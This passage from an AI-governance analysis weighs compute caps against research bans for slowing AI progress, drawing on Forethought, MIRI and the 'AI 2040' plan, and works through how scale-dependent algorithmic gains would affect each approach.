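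The argument is weaker for post-training. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning probably depends on scale but says there is no conclusive evidence. Even if it does, much of that dependence is on having a strong base model, and companies would keep the strong models they already have under a cap on new runs. Forethought's case for relying on a compute cap therefore holds only if new pretraining methods depend on scale and reinforcement learning on existing models soon reaches its limits. MIRI's case for a research ban holds only if at least one of these conditions is false and inspectors can find forbidden research.

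The starting date also matters because, as Forethought suggests, more compute may make new kinds of methods possible. If governments froze compute after developers had scaled up to 10³² FLOP, researchers might find many improvements that would be unavailable at 10²⁷ FLOP. A lower cap would then leave researchers with less compute and fewer improvements to find.

The same reasoning counts against *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project for international control of AI development. According to Forethought, the plan would let the largest training runs grow a millionfold, from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 (about 4.6× a year), while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects this growth to make scale-dependent methods harder to miss, even for researchers with poor judgement about what to try. If so, regulators would have to keep people from noticing or using methods that became more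 obvious every year. For example, a method that saves 17 per cent of the compute today, a gain of 1.2×, would save almost 80 per cent after a millionfold increase if its gain grew with scale as it does for mixture-of-experts models.

The plan would also let compute keep growing. Suppose compute would otherwise grow by 4.2× a year and methods would improve by 3× a year. If all algorithmic progress stopped while compute grew by 4.6× a year, a given rise in effective compute would take about 1.65 times as long. If compute were frozen while methods kept improving by 3× a year, the same rise would take 2.3 times as long. The *AI 2040* plan could still slow AI considerably if most gains were independent of scale and regulators could suppress them. If most gains depend on scale, some would arrive without any new discovery, because developers would use existing methods in larger runs.
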